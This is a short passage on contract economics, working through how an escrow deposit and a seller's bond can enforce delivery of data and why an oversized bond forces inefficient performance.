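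The buyer still needs a way to make the seller pay the 100. It can put its 60 in escrow and ask the seller for a bond of 40, with both sums going to the buyer if the data doesn't arrive. The seller then delivers if the work costs less than 100 and gives up its bond if the work costs more, and the buyer gains 40 either way. As with any bond, the buyer should not decide whether the seller delivered.

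The bond should not be much larger than that. A bond of 200 would deter almost any breach, but it would also force the seller to do the work even if it cost 150. The right amount depends on what the data is worth to the buyer, who has an incentive to exaggerate. If the buyer claimed a value of 140 and the two sides set the bond at 80, the seller would still deliver when the work cost 130, and the two together would lose 30.
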